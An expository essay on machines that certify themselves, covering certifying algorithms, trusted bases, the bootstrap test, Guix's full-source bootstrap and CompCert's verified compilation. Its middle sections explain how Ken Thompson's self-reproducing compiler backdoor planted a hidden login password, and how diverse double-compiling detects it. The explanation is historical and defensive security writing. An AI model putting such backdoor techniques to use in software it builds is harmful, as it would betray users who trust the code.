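# Machines that certify themselves: self-verifying compilers, self-checking provers and learning systems that score their own reliability

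## What it means for a machine to certify itself

A machine certifies itself when people take its own output as grounds for relying on it. This comes up wherever there is too much work for people to check by hand. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, can translate its own source code. A proof assistant, which checks formal proofs that people write in it, can check a proof about itself. A learning system can give each of its answers a probability of being right.

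A checker can certify itself without providing any evidence that it works. The simplest example is one line of code that prints "correct" for every input, including invalid proofs and its own source code. The blogger ezyang, in *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust*, raised this case against typecheckers that prove their own correctness, since a programmer could write a trivial one that always approves itself. A typechecker tests whether the parts of a program fit together, and the most powerful ones can check almost any theorem about code.

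Anyone can expose a checker that always answers "yes" if they give it a statement they already know is false. But that knowledge has to come from a source other than the checker, and most of the dispute over self-certification is about what that source is.

### The vocabulary

A *certificate* is a statement, proof or score that gives grounds for relying on an output or on the system that produced it. A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects certificates. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates both with the problem of deciding whether a graph is bipartite. A graph is a set of dots joined by lines, and it is bipartite if the dots can be painted with two colours so that every line joins dots of different colours. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the user must trust the program. A certifying program also outputs a certificate, which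 is the colouring if the answer is yes and a closed path with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle, if the answer is no. Two colours are not enough for such a path because they would have to alternate along it, and the starting dot would need both. To verify a no, the checker only has to confirm that the path is closed, has an odd number of lines and uses only lines in the graph. The user need not know how the program found the path, or even why every non-bipartite graph contains one.

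A *specification* states exactly what counts as correct, and every proof of correctness is relative to one. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because the specification doesn't require the output to hold the same items as the input. A valid proof that the program meets this specification would not reveal the omission. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, explains that a machine can check whether each step of a proof follows the rules, because that is a formal question. A person still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it to judge whether it means what its author claims in ordinary language, which is an informal question. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, likewise separates the validity of a proof about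 software from the question "did we prove the right thing?"

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. For example, a checker for claims of the form "n is composite" might take a divisor of n as the certificate. Given 91 and the certificate 7, it divides 91 by 7, finds no remainder and accepts. If the programmer forgot to rule out 1 as a divisor, the checker is unsound, because it will also accept the certificate 1 as proof that 7 is composite.

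A checker that rejects everything is sound, but it is as useless as one that accepts everything. In *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro (2019) describes a small proof checker that he intends to verify down to its own machine code, and he points out that a verifier that always fails would satisfy his specification. His remedy is to run the verifier on theorems people care about and confirm that it reports success.

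A logic is *sound* if it proves only true statements. It is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, which is a weaker property. A logic whose only axiom is the false statement "91 is prime", with no rules of arithmetic to refute it, is consistent but unsound.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee itself does not cover. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security, which people who verify software later adapted to correctness. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) gives an unusually plain inventory of its trusted base. The paper uses a computer search to find the fewest comparisons that a fixed sorting circuit needs. The search program is outside the trusted base because it produces a certificate, and a bad certificate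 would fail the check. The certificate checker is also outside because a formal proof covers its code. Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that checked that proof, is inside. The paper adds that the trusted base should not be expected to be free of all bugs.

"Trusted" is therefore a misleading word, as Carneiro remarks, because correctness depends on a trusted component whether or not it deserves the trust. The trusted base is also larger than it looks. Buiras and Palmskog (2020), in *Interactive Theorem Proving and Program Verification*, include at least the hardware, the operating system and the low-level libraries. Kumar adds the formal models. A proof about machine code uses a mathematical description of the processor, and somebody has to trust that real processors match it.

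### Three loops

People use "the machine checks itself" for quite different arrangements, which would establish different things even if everything went well.

*Self-application* means running a tool on its own source code. Kumar treats self-compilation as a benchmark for compilers, which is fair because success shows that the compiler can handle at least one large, realistic program. It does not show that the output is correct, since nothing has been checked against a specification. Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can pass a hidden flaw from one generation of itself to the next without any trace in the source code.

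In a *self-proof*, a tool or a logic proves a theorem about itself. Kumar proposes this as the matching benchmark for theorem provers. A self-proof can establish much more than a test can, since a theorem such as "whatever this program accepts is provable" covers every input the program will ever receive. However, the proof may not be trustworthy. If a prover has a bug, Carneiro (2019) writes in *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch*, "the bug may be exploited to prove it does not have a bug". Davis (2007), in *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*, likens the exercise to asking someone whether they ever lie. Logics have a similar problem. Like an always-yes checker, an inconsistent logic of the usual kind proves every statement, including its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent logic of ordinary strength cannot prove its own consistency.

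A self-proof is still useful. Carneiro thinks it raises the guarantee a great deal, although the prover stays in the trusted base. One reason is that a self-proof, where it is possible, replaces trust in every run of the checker with trust in a single run. If the checker handled this one proof correctly, and the specification is the right one, it handles other proofs correctly too.

In *self-scoring*, a system estimates the quality of its own answers. A learning system might score one answer 0.8 and another 0.95. If the scores are calibrated, about eight in ten of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Calibration is a statistical property of many answers and proves nothing about any single one. A system that scores every answer 1.0 is the self-scoring version of the always-yes checker.

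Real projects mix these arrangements, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. In *Self-Certification*, Strub, Swamy and colleagues (2012) wrote a typechecker for the programming language F* in F* itself, gave it a specification and ran it on its own code, which is self-application. The run produced a derivation, a step-by-step record of why the code passes. They exported the derivation to Coq, a separate proof assistant now called Rocq, and checked it there, so the guarantee depends on a check made outside F*.

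Davis completed the theorem prover Milawa in 2009, and Moore calls it self-verifying in *Milawa*. Davis proved that whenever Milawa claims to have proved a formula, there exists a proof of it that a separate proof checker would accept. The checker confirmed Davis's argument. This is a strong result, but its strength depends on the checker.

### What a passed check is worth

All of these arrangements end in a pass of some sort. A passed check is evidence to the extent that a faulty system would have failed it. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio,

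P(pass | sound) / P(pass | faulty),

where "sound" stands for a system that does what its specification requires and "faulty" for one that does not. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion: the odds that the system is sound, after the pass, are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

We can start with a probability of 0.9 that the system is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. Some doubt is realistic even for mature tools. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) reports that people have found, on average, one critical bug a year in Coq. Sound and faulty systems are both certain to pass the always-yes check, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.9.

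Suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of being sound, and it passes a check that a sound system always passes and a faulty one passes one time in five. The overall probability of a pass is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. After a pass, the probability that the system is sound rises to 0.9/0.92, or about 0.98, and the probability that it is faulty falls from ten per cent to about two.

| Check | P(pass given sound) | P(pass given faulty) | Ratio | 0.9 becomes | 0.5 becomes |
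|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Faulty systems pass one time in five | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Right 99 times in 100 either way | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| "The tool reported no warnings" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The last row is an invented case in which a pass is evidence against the system. A sound tool gives a warning half the time, while the usual fault is a broken warning routine that never reports anything, so a run with no warnings makes the fault more likely.

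The third row resembles Blum and Kannan's definition of a program checker in theoretical computer science. As Mori and Itoh summarise it in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, the checker must, with high probability, output "correct" when the program is correct and "incorrect" when it is not. The checker calls the program under test, so the program takes part in its own examination. A pass is still evidence, because a checker that always says yes cannot meet the requirement for incorrect programs. A procedure can therefore be circular without having a ratio of 1, and the ratio determines how much a pass is worth.

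P(pass | faulty) is hard to estimate. An engineer can plant faults and count how many the check misses, but this tests only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of. The probability also depends on the kind of fault. Suppose the probability of a fault is 0.1, made up of 0.09 for accidental faults, all of which the check catches, and 0.01 for faults that somebody designed to pass it. A pass then raises the probability of soundness from 0.9 to 0.9/0.91, or about 0.99. Repeating the same check cannot raise it further, because the only faults still possible are those the check cannot detect.

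### Two theses about the loop

On one view, called the regress thesis here, every certification ends in something that certifies itself. To trust a long proof, people check it with a program, and to trust the program, they prove it correct. That proof is also long, so a program has to check it. Pollack extends the problem to the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. He objects that belief in a verification of the whole stack "cannot be well founded", because the original problem was how to trust a proof checker. He allows that a very simple platform, one that a reader could understand directly, might avoid this. Kumar sees a risk of infinite regress and writes that "a line must be drawn somewhere". In *Bootstrapping Compiler-Verifiers*, Carneiro (2018) set out to describe a program that accepts other programs only with a proof that they meet their specifications, and that could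 certify itself in the same way. He found that its logic would have to prove its own consistency, and he settled for a weaker, relative guarantee.

A defender of the regress thesis has to show more than that every guarantee leaves a trusted base, which nobody disputes, because a base can be unproved without certifying itself. Davis's draft of his basic proof checker came to under 1,000 lines, and someone who reads those lines and sees why they work has grounds for trusting the checker that don't come from its own output. The defender must therefore show that reading, testing and comparing are circular too. Pollack offers some support for this by pointing out that a person who follows a proof on paper already relies on their nervous system to identify symbols consistently, and on their short-term memory. The main question is whether that kind of reliance is self-certification or just the ordinary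 condition of knowing anything.

The rival view, the outside-check thesis, is that the loop is a design fault that an outside check removes. McConnell and colleagues argue that a user with a certificate and a simple checker can be sure of an output without trusting the program that produced it, and they count more than a hundred algorithms that already work this way. Davis planned his prover similarly. Mathematicians could establish the soundness of a simple checker by reading it, and that checker would accept a proof that a powerful prover was sound. Pollack's doubts may help the other side, but he also supports outside checks, advising that a proof be rechecked with a small independent checker and on several unrelated platforms.

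This thesis is harder to defend in practice. Its defender must show that an outside check exists for the tasks that matter, and McConnell and colleagues concede that for many problems nobody yet knows a certifying algorithm. The check must also make P(pass | faulty) low for the faults the system actually has, and a checker that misses the same faults leaves it close to 1. Finally, the checker must be so much simpler than the system it checks that people can trust it without a further checker. Not every checker meets this last condition. Pollack repeats Moore's remark that the code of NQTHM, an older prover, was for years longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who doubted those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the prover.

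## Compilers that compile themselves

Someone who doubts a program can read its source code, but the processor runs the executable, a file of machine instructions that a compiler made from the source. Reading the source therefore helps only if the compiler translated it faithfully. The compiler is also an executable with its own source code. If an earlier version of the same compiler translated that code, trusting the compiler requires trusting the earlier version too.

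### How a language gets its first compiler

A self-hosting compiler can compile its own source only once it exists as an executable, so something else has to produce the first executable. Programmers usually write the first compiler in an older language that already has a compiler. They can also write a very small compiler directly in machine code, supporting only part of the new language, and then write a better compiler in that part. Once the compiler can handle everything its own source uses, each version can compile the next. For example, GCC, the standard C compiler on most Linux systems, can compile the source of TinyCC, a much smaller C compiler by Fabrice Bellard. The resulting executable can then compile the next version of TinyCC without GCC.

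The starting point for building a compiler may disappear within a few years. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) gives examples from the GNU project, which develops GCC. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, and the usual C++ compiler on Linux is GCC itself. The GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. GCC added support for RISC-V, a newer family of processors, only after it already required C++, so RISC-V machines had no older C-only version to start from. A developer, Ekaitz Zarraga, had to backport the support to GCC 4.6.5.

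### The bootstrap test

Many compiler projects, including GCC, use self-compilation as a test. Write c(s,e) for the executable that results when the executable e compiles the source s. Let s be the source of a self-hosting compiler, and let m be any compiler that can compile it. The test has three stages:

m0 = c(s,m)

m1 = c(s,m0)

m2 = c(s,m1)

The compiler passes if m1 and m2 are identical, bit for bit. The first two results, m0 and m1, usually differ, because they come from different compilers, m and m0, which rarely choose the same machine instructions for the same source. But if m translated s correctly, then m0 behaves as s prescribes. If s also describes a correct compiler, m1 behaves that way too. So m0 and m1 should produce the same output when they compile s, which makes m1 and m2 identical. The argument also requires the compiler to be deterministic, meaning that the same input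 always gives the same output.

The test is good at catching accidental errors. Suppose a programmer adds an optimisation to s that generates wrong code for long loops, and s has one long loop, in the part that decides which instructions to use. The older compiler m doesn't have this fault, so m0 implements the faulty source exactly. But m0 miscompiles the long loop when it compiles s, so m1 chooses different instructions from m0. The outputs m1 and m2 will then differ, and the test fails.

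The test does not detect an error in a feature that s never uses. For example, if the compiler translates division of decimal fractions incorrectly but s contains no such division, m1 and m2 will still be identical.

A compiler can also pass when it is wrong about a feature that s does use. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. Suppose m has 12 built in instead, and s handles the character with a line that amounts to "when the program contains \v, output \v". When m compiles s, it replaces the second \v with 12, so m0 also has 12 built in, and so do m1 and m2. The test passes and s contains no mistake, yet every executable is wrong. For faults of this kind, P(pass | faulty) is 1, so a pass is no evidence against them.

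### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

An attacker can use the same mechanism deliberately. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated the security of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, for the US Air Force. They pointed out that an intruder could hide a trap door, a secret way into the system, in the Multics compiler for the language PL/I. Since the compiler was itself written in PL/I, they wrote, "the trap door can maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled". They thought this kind of trap door would be harder to build than others, but quite practical.

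Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in 1984 in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He began with a program that prints its own source code. Such a program usually stores most of its text as data and prints that text twice, once as the data and once as the code that does the printing. This avoids the need to store a complete copy of the program inside itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The program can also carry any amount of extra code, which it reproduces along with the rest.

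Thompson next showed how to add the vertical tab, \v, to a C compiler that lacks it. A programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result, then replaces the 11 with \v. The new source compiles correctly because the installed compiler already has the number built in. From then on, 11 appears nowhere in the source and passes only from one executable to the next. Thompson considered this as close to a learning program as he had seen.

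The attack combines the two. Thompson added two pieces of code to the source of the C compiler. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and inserted a hidden password while compiling it. The other recognised the source of the C compiler and inserted both pieces, using the self-printing program's technique to reproduce its own code. He compiled the altered source to get a corrupted executable b, installed it, and deleted both pieces from the source. The source s was clean again, but c(s,b) contained both pieces, and so did every compiler made from c(s,b).

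This attack defeats most of the obvious precautions. The source code of the compiler and the login program contains no trace of it. Recompiling everything doesn't help, because b does the recompiling. If the users start the bootstrap test from b, then m0, m1 and m2 are all corrupted, m1 equals m2, and the test passes. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the attack either, since b behaves correctly on every input except two. Someone could study b with a disassembler, which translates machine code into a readable form, but Thompson had arranged for the disassembler to hide the attack. He concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot make it safe to run code from an untrusted origin.

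Thompson tried the compiler on colleagues at Bell Labs. By his later account, his group tempted the Unix support group to install it by advertising a new feature that the support group's old compiler could not handle. Within about a month, the support group's login program had the hidden password. Later, someone in the support group noticed something odd in the corrupted executable's symbol table, which lists names that the file contains, and began to investigate. At one point the investigators told the compiler to output assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, and turned that text into a new executable. Thompson's code was inactive in this mode, so the new compiler was clean. The altered login program also disappeared some months later. The support group seems to have removed the attack without finding out what it was.

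The episode also shows a weakness of the attack. It has to recognise the compiler's source every time, even after the source has changed. If it fails once, the next compiler is clean. An attacker can reduce the risk by including several ways of recognising the source, but each addition makes discovery more likely. Compilers have also been attacked in practice. Win32.Induc, a virus that researchers found in 2009, altered installations of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

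### Why a correct source is not enough

Around 2000 Wolfgang Goerigk, who worked on compiler verification, gave Thompson's argument a precise form. Verification here means proving mathematically that a compiler's source prescribes correct translations. Goerigk used the theorem prover ACL2 to develop a small Lisp compiler with a correct source s and two executables, one correct and one corrupted. Each executable reproduces itself exactly when it compiles s, so both pass the bootstrap test. Both also compile an ordinary program, such as a factorial program, correctly. But their outputs differ when they compile a particular login program.

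A proof that s is correct is only about the source, so it can't be used to tell the two executables apart. To extend the proof to an executable c(s,e), someone has to show that e translated s correctly. If e is an earlier executable of the same compiler, whether it did so is the original question. Goerigk's remedy was to inspect the executable and compare it with the source, which is slow when a compiler heavily rearranges code to make it faster. CakeML, a verified compiler, avoids this problem because its proof covers the executable itself.

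### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Most compilers have no proof of any kind, and for these there is a cheaper check. Henry Spencer suggested it in a short post in 1998. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, names it diverse double-compiling and reports the work he did on it between 2005 and 2009. Let a be the suspect executable, s its source, and t a second compiler that can compile s. The tester compiles twice:

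x = c(s,t)

y = c(s,x)

and then compares y with a. If the two are identical, bit for bit, then a does what s prescribes.

The tester compares a with the file that x produces when it compiles s. Wheeler says the most stubborn misunderstanding of his method is that these files shouldn't be expected to match, because different compilers produce different code. For that reason x and a will almost always differ, but the tester doesn't compare those two. If t translated s correctly, x behaves as s prescribes. An untampered a behaves the same way, and it reproduces itself when it compiles s. Since x does the same job on the same input, it must also output a. Similarly, two C compilers will turn a program that prints 2+2 into different executables, but both will print 4.

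If a contains Thompson's attack and t does not, then x and y are clean, so y differs from a. The method also catches the mistaken vertical tab. If t has 11 built in, x and y will have 11 where a has 12.

The description so far assumes that the compiler compiled its own source. If a different compiler made a, the tester first compiles the source p of that parent compiler, which gives x = c(p,t), and then uses x to compile s as before. The parent is often an older version of the same compiler.

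For a match to prove anything, several conditions have to hold:

- The second compiler translates s correctly. It must support the language that s uses, including any non-standard extensions, and it must not contain hidden code that affects this translation.
- The compiler that s describes can itself translate s correctly.
- The attacker does not control the machines and operating systems that run the two compilations, the program that compares the files, or the route by which the tester obtained a and s.

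The tester also needs some assurance that an honest compiler will pass, which requires a deterministic compiler and the same source, settings and build instructions that the supplier used. If the compiler relies on random numbers, it must let the tester fix them in advance. The tester must also remove any dates and times that the compiler writes into its output, or make them match.

Wheeler formalised these conditions and proved that if the outputs match, the executable corresponds to its source code. He also proved that the outputs will match if the compilers have not been tampered with. The automatic prover Prover9 found the proofs, and Ivy, a simple separate checker that its developers had proved sound with ACL2, confirmed every step. Wheeler used another program, Mace4, to show that his assumptions were consistent.

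A mismatch is harder to interpret because it shows that some condition failed, but not which one. A harmless difference in the build can also cause a mismatch.

### What happened when Wheeler tried it

His first subject was TinyCC version 0.9.22, with GCC as the second compiler. TinyCC reproduced itself exactly, but the double compilation gave a different file. After a long search he found two innocent causes. TinyCC mistranslated a conversion between sizes of number, and its own source used that conversion to decide whether a constant would fit into one byte. A TinyCC that had compiled itself therefore sometimes used four bytes where one was enough, which made the code longer but did not break it. The other cause was a number that needs ten bytes but occupies twelve. TinyCC never set the last two, so they held whatever was already in memory. He worked around both problems in the source,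 and the files matched. The first problem made TinyCC a real example of a consistently wrong compiler, which had passed the self-compilation check because it reproduced its own error every time.

Next he tested Goerigk's two Lisp executables, after adapting them to Common Lisp, using an existing Common Lisp system as the second compiler. The double compilation produced a file identical to the correct executable and different from the corrupted one. The corrupted executable had additional instructions that compared the input with a login program and inserted extra code if they matched.

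GCC is much larger, and Wheeler included it to show that the method works on a compiler that industry uses. He first tried to check the GCC executable that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the file. He then used another version of GCC to make his own executable of GCC 3.0.4, and treated that executable as the suspect compiler. The second compiler came from a separate company, Intel, and because it was proprietary, it could not legally contain much of GCC's code. Wheeler chose such an old version of GCC because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer ones.

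The files did not match at first. GCC had stored the name of the directory where he built it, so he had to use the same name both times. The greater problem was that GCC's build procedure, which was supposed to recompile the whole compiler at each stage, skipped a library called libiberty at the second stage and copied the old version. As a result, the finished executable mixed code from two compilers, contrary to GCC's documentation. Once he forced the procedure to rebuild the library, the files matched bit for bit.

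The demonstration shows that the method scales, but it did not verify any copy of GCC that people were using. Verifying those copies would have required suppliers to make their builds repeatable.

Software developers now call a build *reproducible* if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Janneke dates the growth of interest in this to 2013, though the GNU project had done much of the same work in the early 1990s and later forgot it. A reproducible build exposes a supplier who swaps the executable after compiling it, because other people will get a different file. Thompson's attack goes undetected, because everyone who builds the program with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted file. The comparison becomes useful against the attack when somebody repeats it with an unrelated compiler.

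### Why the second compiler may have faults

Diverse double-compiling still requires trust in the compiler t, but only to translate one program, s, correctly. The compiler may be slow and may mistranslate every other program. Wheeler even allows t to be malicious, as long as its hidden code does not affect the compilation of s.

Even a fault that does affect the compilation will usually produce a false alarm rather than a false pass. If a is corrupted, the check passes only if x compiles the clean source s into a y that matches a, including the hidden code. So t would have to put code into x that inserts the same attack into y, bit for bit. Separately written programs do share accidental faults more often than chance would predict, but two teams are unlikely to accidentally write code that recognises a compiler and reproduces itself inside it.

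An attacker could arrange it by corrupting both compilers, but the defender chooses t and can do so after the attack is in place. A compiler older than the suspect is a good choice, because its makers could hardly have written code to recognise a program that did not yet exist. The defender can also use several second compilers, or write one and keep it secret.

As an invented example, suppose that compiler a has a one in a hundred chance of containing Thompson's attack, and that an honest compiler passes both tests. Passing a bootstrap test that starts from compiler a leaves that probability at one in a hundred. If compiler t has a one in a thousand chance of planting the same attack, a successful double compilation lowers the probability to about one in 100,000.

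Often, t would be too slow to use for everything, or would lack features that people need. Wheeler also argues that using only t would replace total trust in one compiler with total trust in another. When t serves only as a check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers.

A match does not show that the source is harmless. Wheeler mentions an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 that inserted code into compiled programs to report usage data, with little documentation. Double compilation would not normally detect this. People still have to read s, which is far easier than reading the executable. Reading only the current version may not be enough, because an attacker could add the hidden code to the source of one version and remove it from the next, by which time the executable would insert it into later versions on its own. The safest defence is to repeat the double compilation for every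 release before anyone compiles with it.

After a match, the trusted base no longer includes a's faithfulness. It still includes t's translation of s, the conditions under which the tester ran the two compilations and the comparison, and the judgement of whoever read the source.

### Building everything from a seed

The other remedy is to do without the inherited executable. Janneke describes software as *bootstrappable* when it does not depend on a ready-made executable (a *binary seed*) that nobody can build from source. In this view, Thompson's attack is a symptom of an incomplete bootstrap. If everybody can build the compiler from something small enough to check by hand, they don't have to trust an earlier compiler that may be corrupted.

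Most Linux distributions are far from this. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of the GNU Guix manual, puts the traditional set of starting executables at about 250 MB, including a C compiler, a C library, a command shell and various small tools. People take these files for granted, and they are nearly impossible to inspect.

The Guix developers reduced the set in steps. They first replaced GCC, the C library and related tools with two much simpler packages, GNU Mes and MesCC-Tools, and reported that this cut the set by about 120 MB, or half. A second reduction left about 60 MiB. In 2023 they removed the executables of Mes and MesCC-Tools as well. Janneke announced that the more than 22,000 packages in Guix were now built up from a 357-byte program.

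That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignores comments, and outputs the byte that each pair stands for. The digits 58, for instance, become the byte 58, which is the x86 instruction to take a value from the top of the stack. The source of hex0 is itself such a file, with comments that explain the digits. Guix treats the 357-byte executable as source code because anyone can convert the text into the executable and back.

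Hex0 is also self-hosting, meaning that it outputs itself when it processes its own source. This is weak evidence that it can be trusted, since Thompson's compiler did the same. The better evidence is that a person can translate its 357 bytes with a pencil and the processor manual and understand what each instruction does, which no one could do for GCC.

From there each program builds a slightly more capable one. Hex0 builds hex1, which allows short labels in place of some numerical addresses, and hex2 allows longer labels. An assembler and a very limited C compiler come next, and they lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a larger part of C. M2-Planet compiles Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme written in about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes then runs a C compiler written in Scheme, and that compiler can build a modified TinyCC. TinyCC leads to GCC 2.95.3 and other old GNU programs, which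 lead to the current versions by way of GCC 4.9.4. The chain includes the old programs because, as we saw, the newer ones can no longer be built from so little.

Besides the 357-byte seed, Guix needs a program to run the first build steps. It uses a ready-made executable of Guile, another implementation of Scheme. Janneke gives its size as about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. This program handles the files on which everything else depends, so a corrupted copy could change them between steps. It would have to recognise the right files, as Thompson's compiler did, but 25 MiB leaves plenty of room for the code to do that.

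The driver still seems to be there. In February 2026 a user in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) was measuring the size of a package made from the bootstrap Guile, which is weak evidence that Guix had not yet removed it. Guix 1.5, the first numbered release since the 2023 change, came out after three years of development, according to Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More*.

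Progress on other processors is less certain. In 2023 the full bootstrap worked only on PCs with x86 processors. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *GNU Mes 0.27.1 released*, writes that the tools can now bootstrap Guix on two kinds of ARM processor too, but the manual still describes the ARM work as ongoing. Possibly the tools are ready but Guix has not finished adopting them. The same announcement, from August 2025, credits four people with a year's changes to Mes, a very small group for software that a whole distribution depends on.

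A user who builds from the seed no longer has to trust any inherited compiler, but still has to trust the Guile driver and the operating system that runs the builds. Janneke lists the Linux kernel among the problems left to solve. Somebody also has to read the source code of every program in the chain, including decades-old versions of GCC. Even inspecting the seed requires trusting other software, because the reader will probably use a compiled program to display the 357 bytes.

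The two remedies work well together because a compiler built from the seed has a very different ancestry from an ordinary GCC executable, which makes it a good choice for t in a double compilation. Wheeler discusses GNU Mes as a real-world application of his method.

Both remedies leave the hardware in the trusted base. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor with a hidden flaw, called A2, that a single employee at a chip factory could add with as little as one extra logic gate. In principle a tester could apply double compilation to chips, but there is no easy way to tell whether two chips are identical, and Wheeler adds that manufacturers often have no legal right to know what the components they buy are supposed to contain. He sees some hope in an X-ray technique that may be able to map an entire finished chip without damaging it, so that designers could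 compare it with their design.

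## Compilers proved correct

Double compilation can show that an executable matches its source code, but the source may contain errors that make the compiler translate programs wrongly. A verified compiler has a machine-checked proof that rules out such errors. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler for software on which lives depend. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) describes how he used the proof assistant Coq both to write the part of CompCert that generates processor instructions and to prove it correct.

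### What the theorem claims

CompCert's specification is a property called *semantic preservation*. If a source program S has no undefined behaviour and the compiler turns it into code C without reporting an error, every observable behaviour of C is one that S allows.

According to the CompCert manual, observable behaviour covers a program's input and output and whether the program finishes normally, stops on an error or runs forever. It does not include running time or memory use, so a compiler that made every program a thousand times slower could still satisfy the theorem.

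A source program S may allow several behaviours because the C standard leaves some choices open. For example, if the function f prints "f" and g prints "g", a program that computes f() + g() may print "fg" or "gf", since C doesn't fix the order of the calls. CompCert's *Context and motivations* explains that the compiler may choose either order.

The standard sets no requirements for undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Once a program's behaviour is undefined, its compiled version may do anything, and the theorem gives the user no protection.

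The theorem also permits the compiler to give up. Like Carneiro's always-failing verifier, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy its specification.

The theorem is most useful to people who have already proved something about their source code. If every behaviour that S allows keeps a motor below its maximum speed, then C keeps it below that speed too. With an ordinary compiler, a single mistranslation could make what was proved about S false for C.

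### A simulation proof for two lines

The usual way to prove semantic preservation is a *simulation*, which compares the source program and its translation step by step. Take this program:

x = 2 + 3

print x

Suppose one pass of a compiler translates it for a stack machine, which keeps intermediate results in a pile of numbers. The two lines become:

push 2; push 3; add; store x

load x; print

The `push` instruction puts a number on top of the stack, and `add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. `store` moves the top number into a variable, `load` copies a variable's value to the top, and `print` removes the top number and outputs it.

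The proof begins by defining when a state of the source program matches a state of the machine. Here they match if the variables have the same values, the stack is empty, and the machine is about to start the code for the line that the source executes next. If x is 0 on both sides at the start, the states match. The source then executes its first line, which sets x to 5 and prints nothing. The machine does this in four steps, with its stack holding 2, then 2 and 3, then 5, then nothing. Now x is 5 on both sides and the states match again. The source then prints 5, and the machine loads 5 and prints it. Each source step led from matching states to matching states with the same output, so the complete outputs agree.

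A compiler proof has to cover all programs, so it must show that the code for any expression puts the expression's value on top of the stack and leaves everything below unchanged. This is true for a number because the code is a single push, and for a variable because the code is a single load. For a + b, the proof assumes it is true for the smaller expressions a and b. The code for a adds the value of a to the stack, the code for b adds the value of b, and the add instruction replaces both with the sum.

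An error in the compiler would make this argument fail. Suppose the compiler generates the code for b before the code for a. The argument still works for addition but fails for subtraction, because the machine would compute 3 − 5 instead of 5 − 3. Undefined behaviour does not make the argument fail, because if a line divides by zero, the source program has no next step for the machine to match.

Optimisations complicate the argument. If the compiler deletes a useless line such as y = y, the source program takes a step while the machine takes none. One such step is harmless, but a source program that repeats the line forever might then match a machine that has stopped. The proof must therefore show that the source can take only finitely many such steps in a row, usually by defining a number that falls with each one and cannot go below zero.

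The argument so far shows that the machine can do what the source program does, but semantic preservation requires that the machine do nothing else. If the machine is deterministic, this follows, because it has only one behaviour for a given input.

John McCarthy and James Painter published the first compiler proof in 1967, for a compiler that translated only arithmetic expressions. CompCert translates C into assembly language in 15 passes, using 8 intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, so together the 15 proofs show that the assembly code preserves the behaviour of the C source. On paper, the full proof would fill hundreds of pages. According to CompCert's manual, no mathematician would be willing to check them, so the proof assistant Coq checks the proof.

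### Checking each output instead

A proof like this covers every program the compiler translates, but developers have to repair it whenever they change the compiler. They can instead leave the compiler unproved and check each translation, a method called *translation validation*. After the compiler turns S into C, a separate program, the validator, accepts C only if it can establish that C preserves the behaviour of S.

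For example, a compiler might swap two instructions so that the processor wastes less time waiting:

a = x + 1

b = y × 2

The validator runs both versions with symbols instead of numbers. If x and y start with unknown values X and Y, both versions end with a = X + 1 and b = Y × 2, so the validator accepts the swap. If the second line had been x = 7, the original would give a = X + 1 but the swapped version would give a = 8, and the validator would reject the swap. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler chose the order.

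A validator can also reject a correct translation. If the compiler replaces y × 2 with y + y and the validator has no rule that these are equal, compilation fails, which is annoying for the user but produces no wrong code.

Validation and proof can also be combined. If someone proves once that the validator accepts only correct translations, then a compiler that outputs compiled code only after the validator accepts it satisfies semantic preservation, even if the rest of the compiler has bugs.

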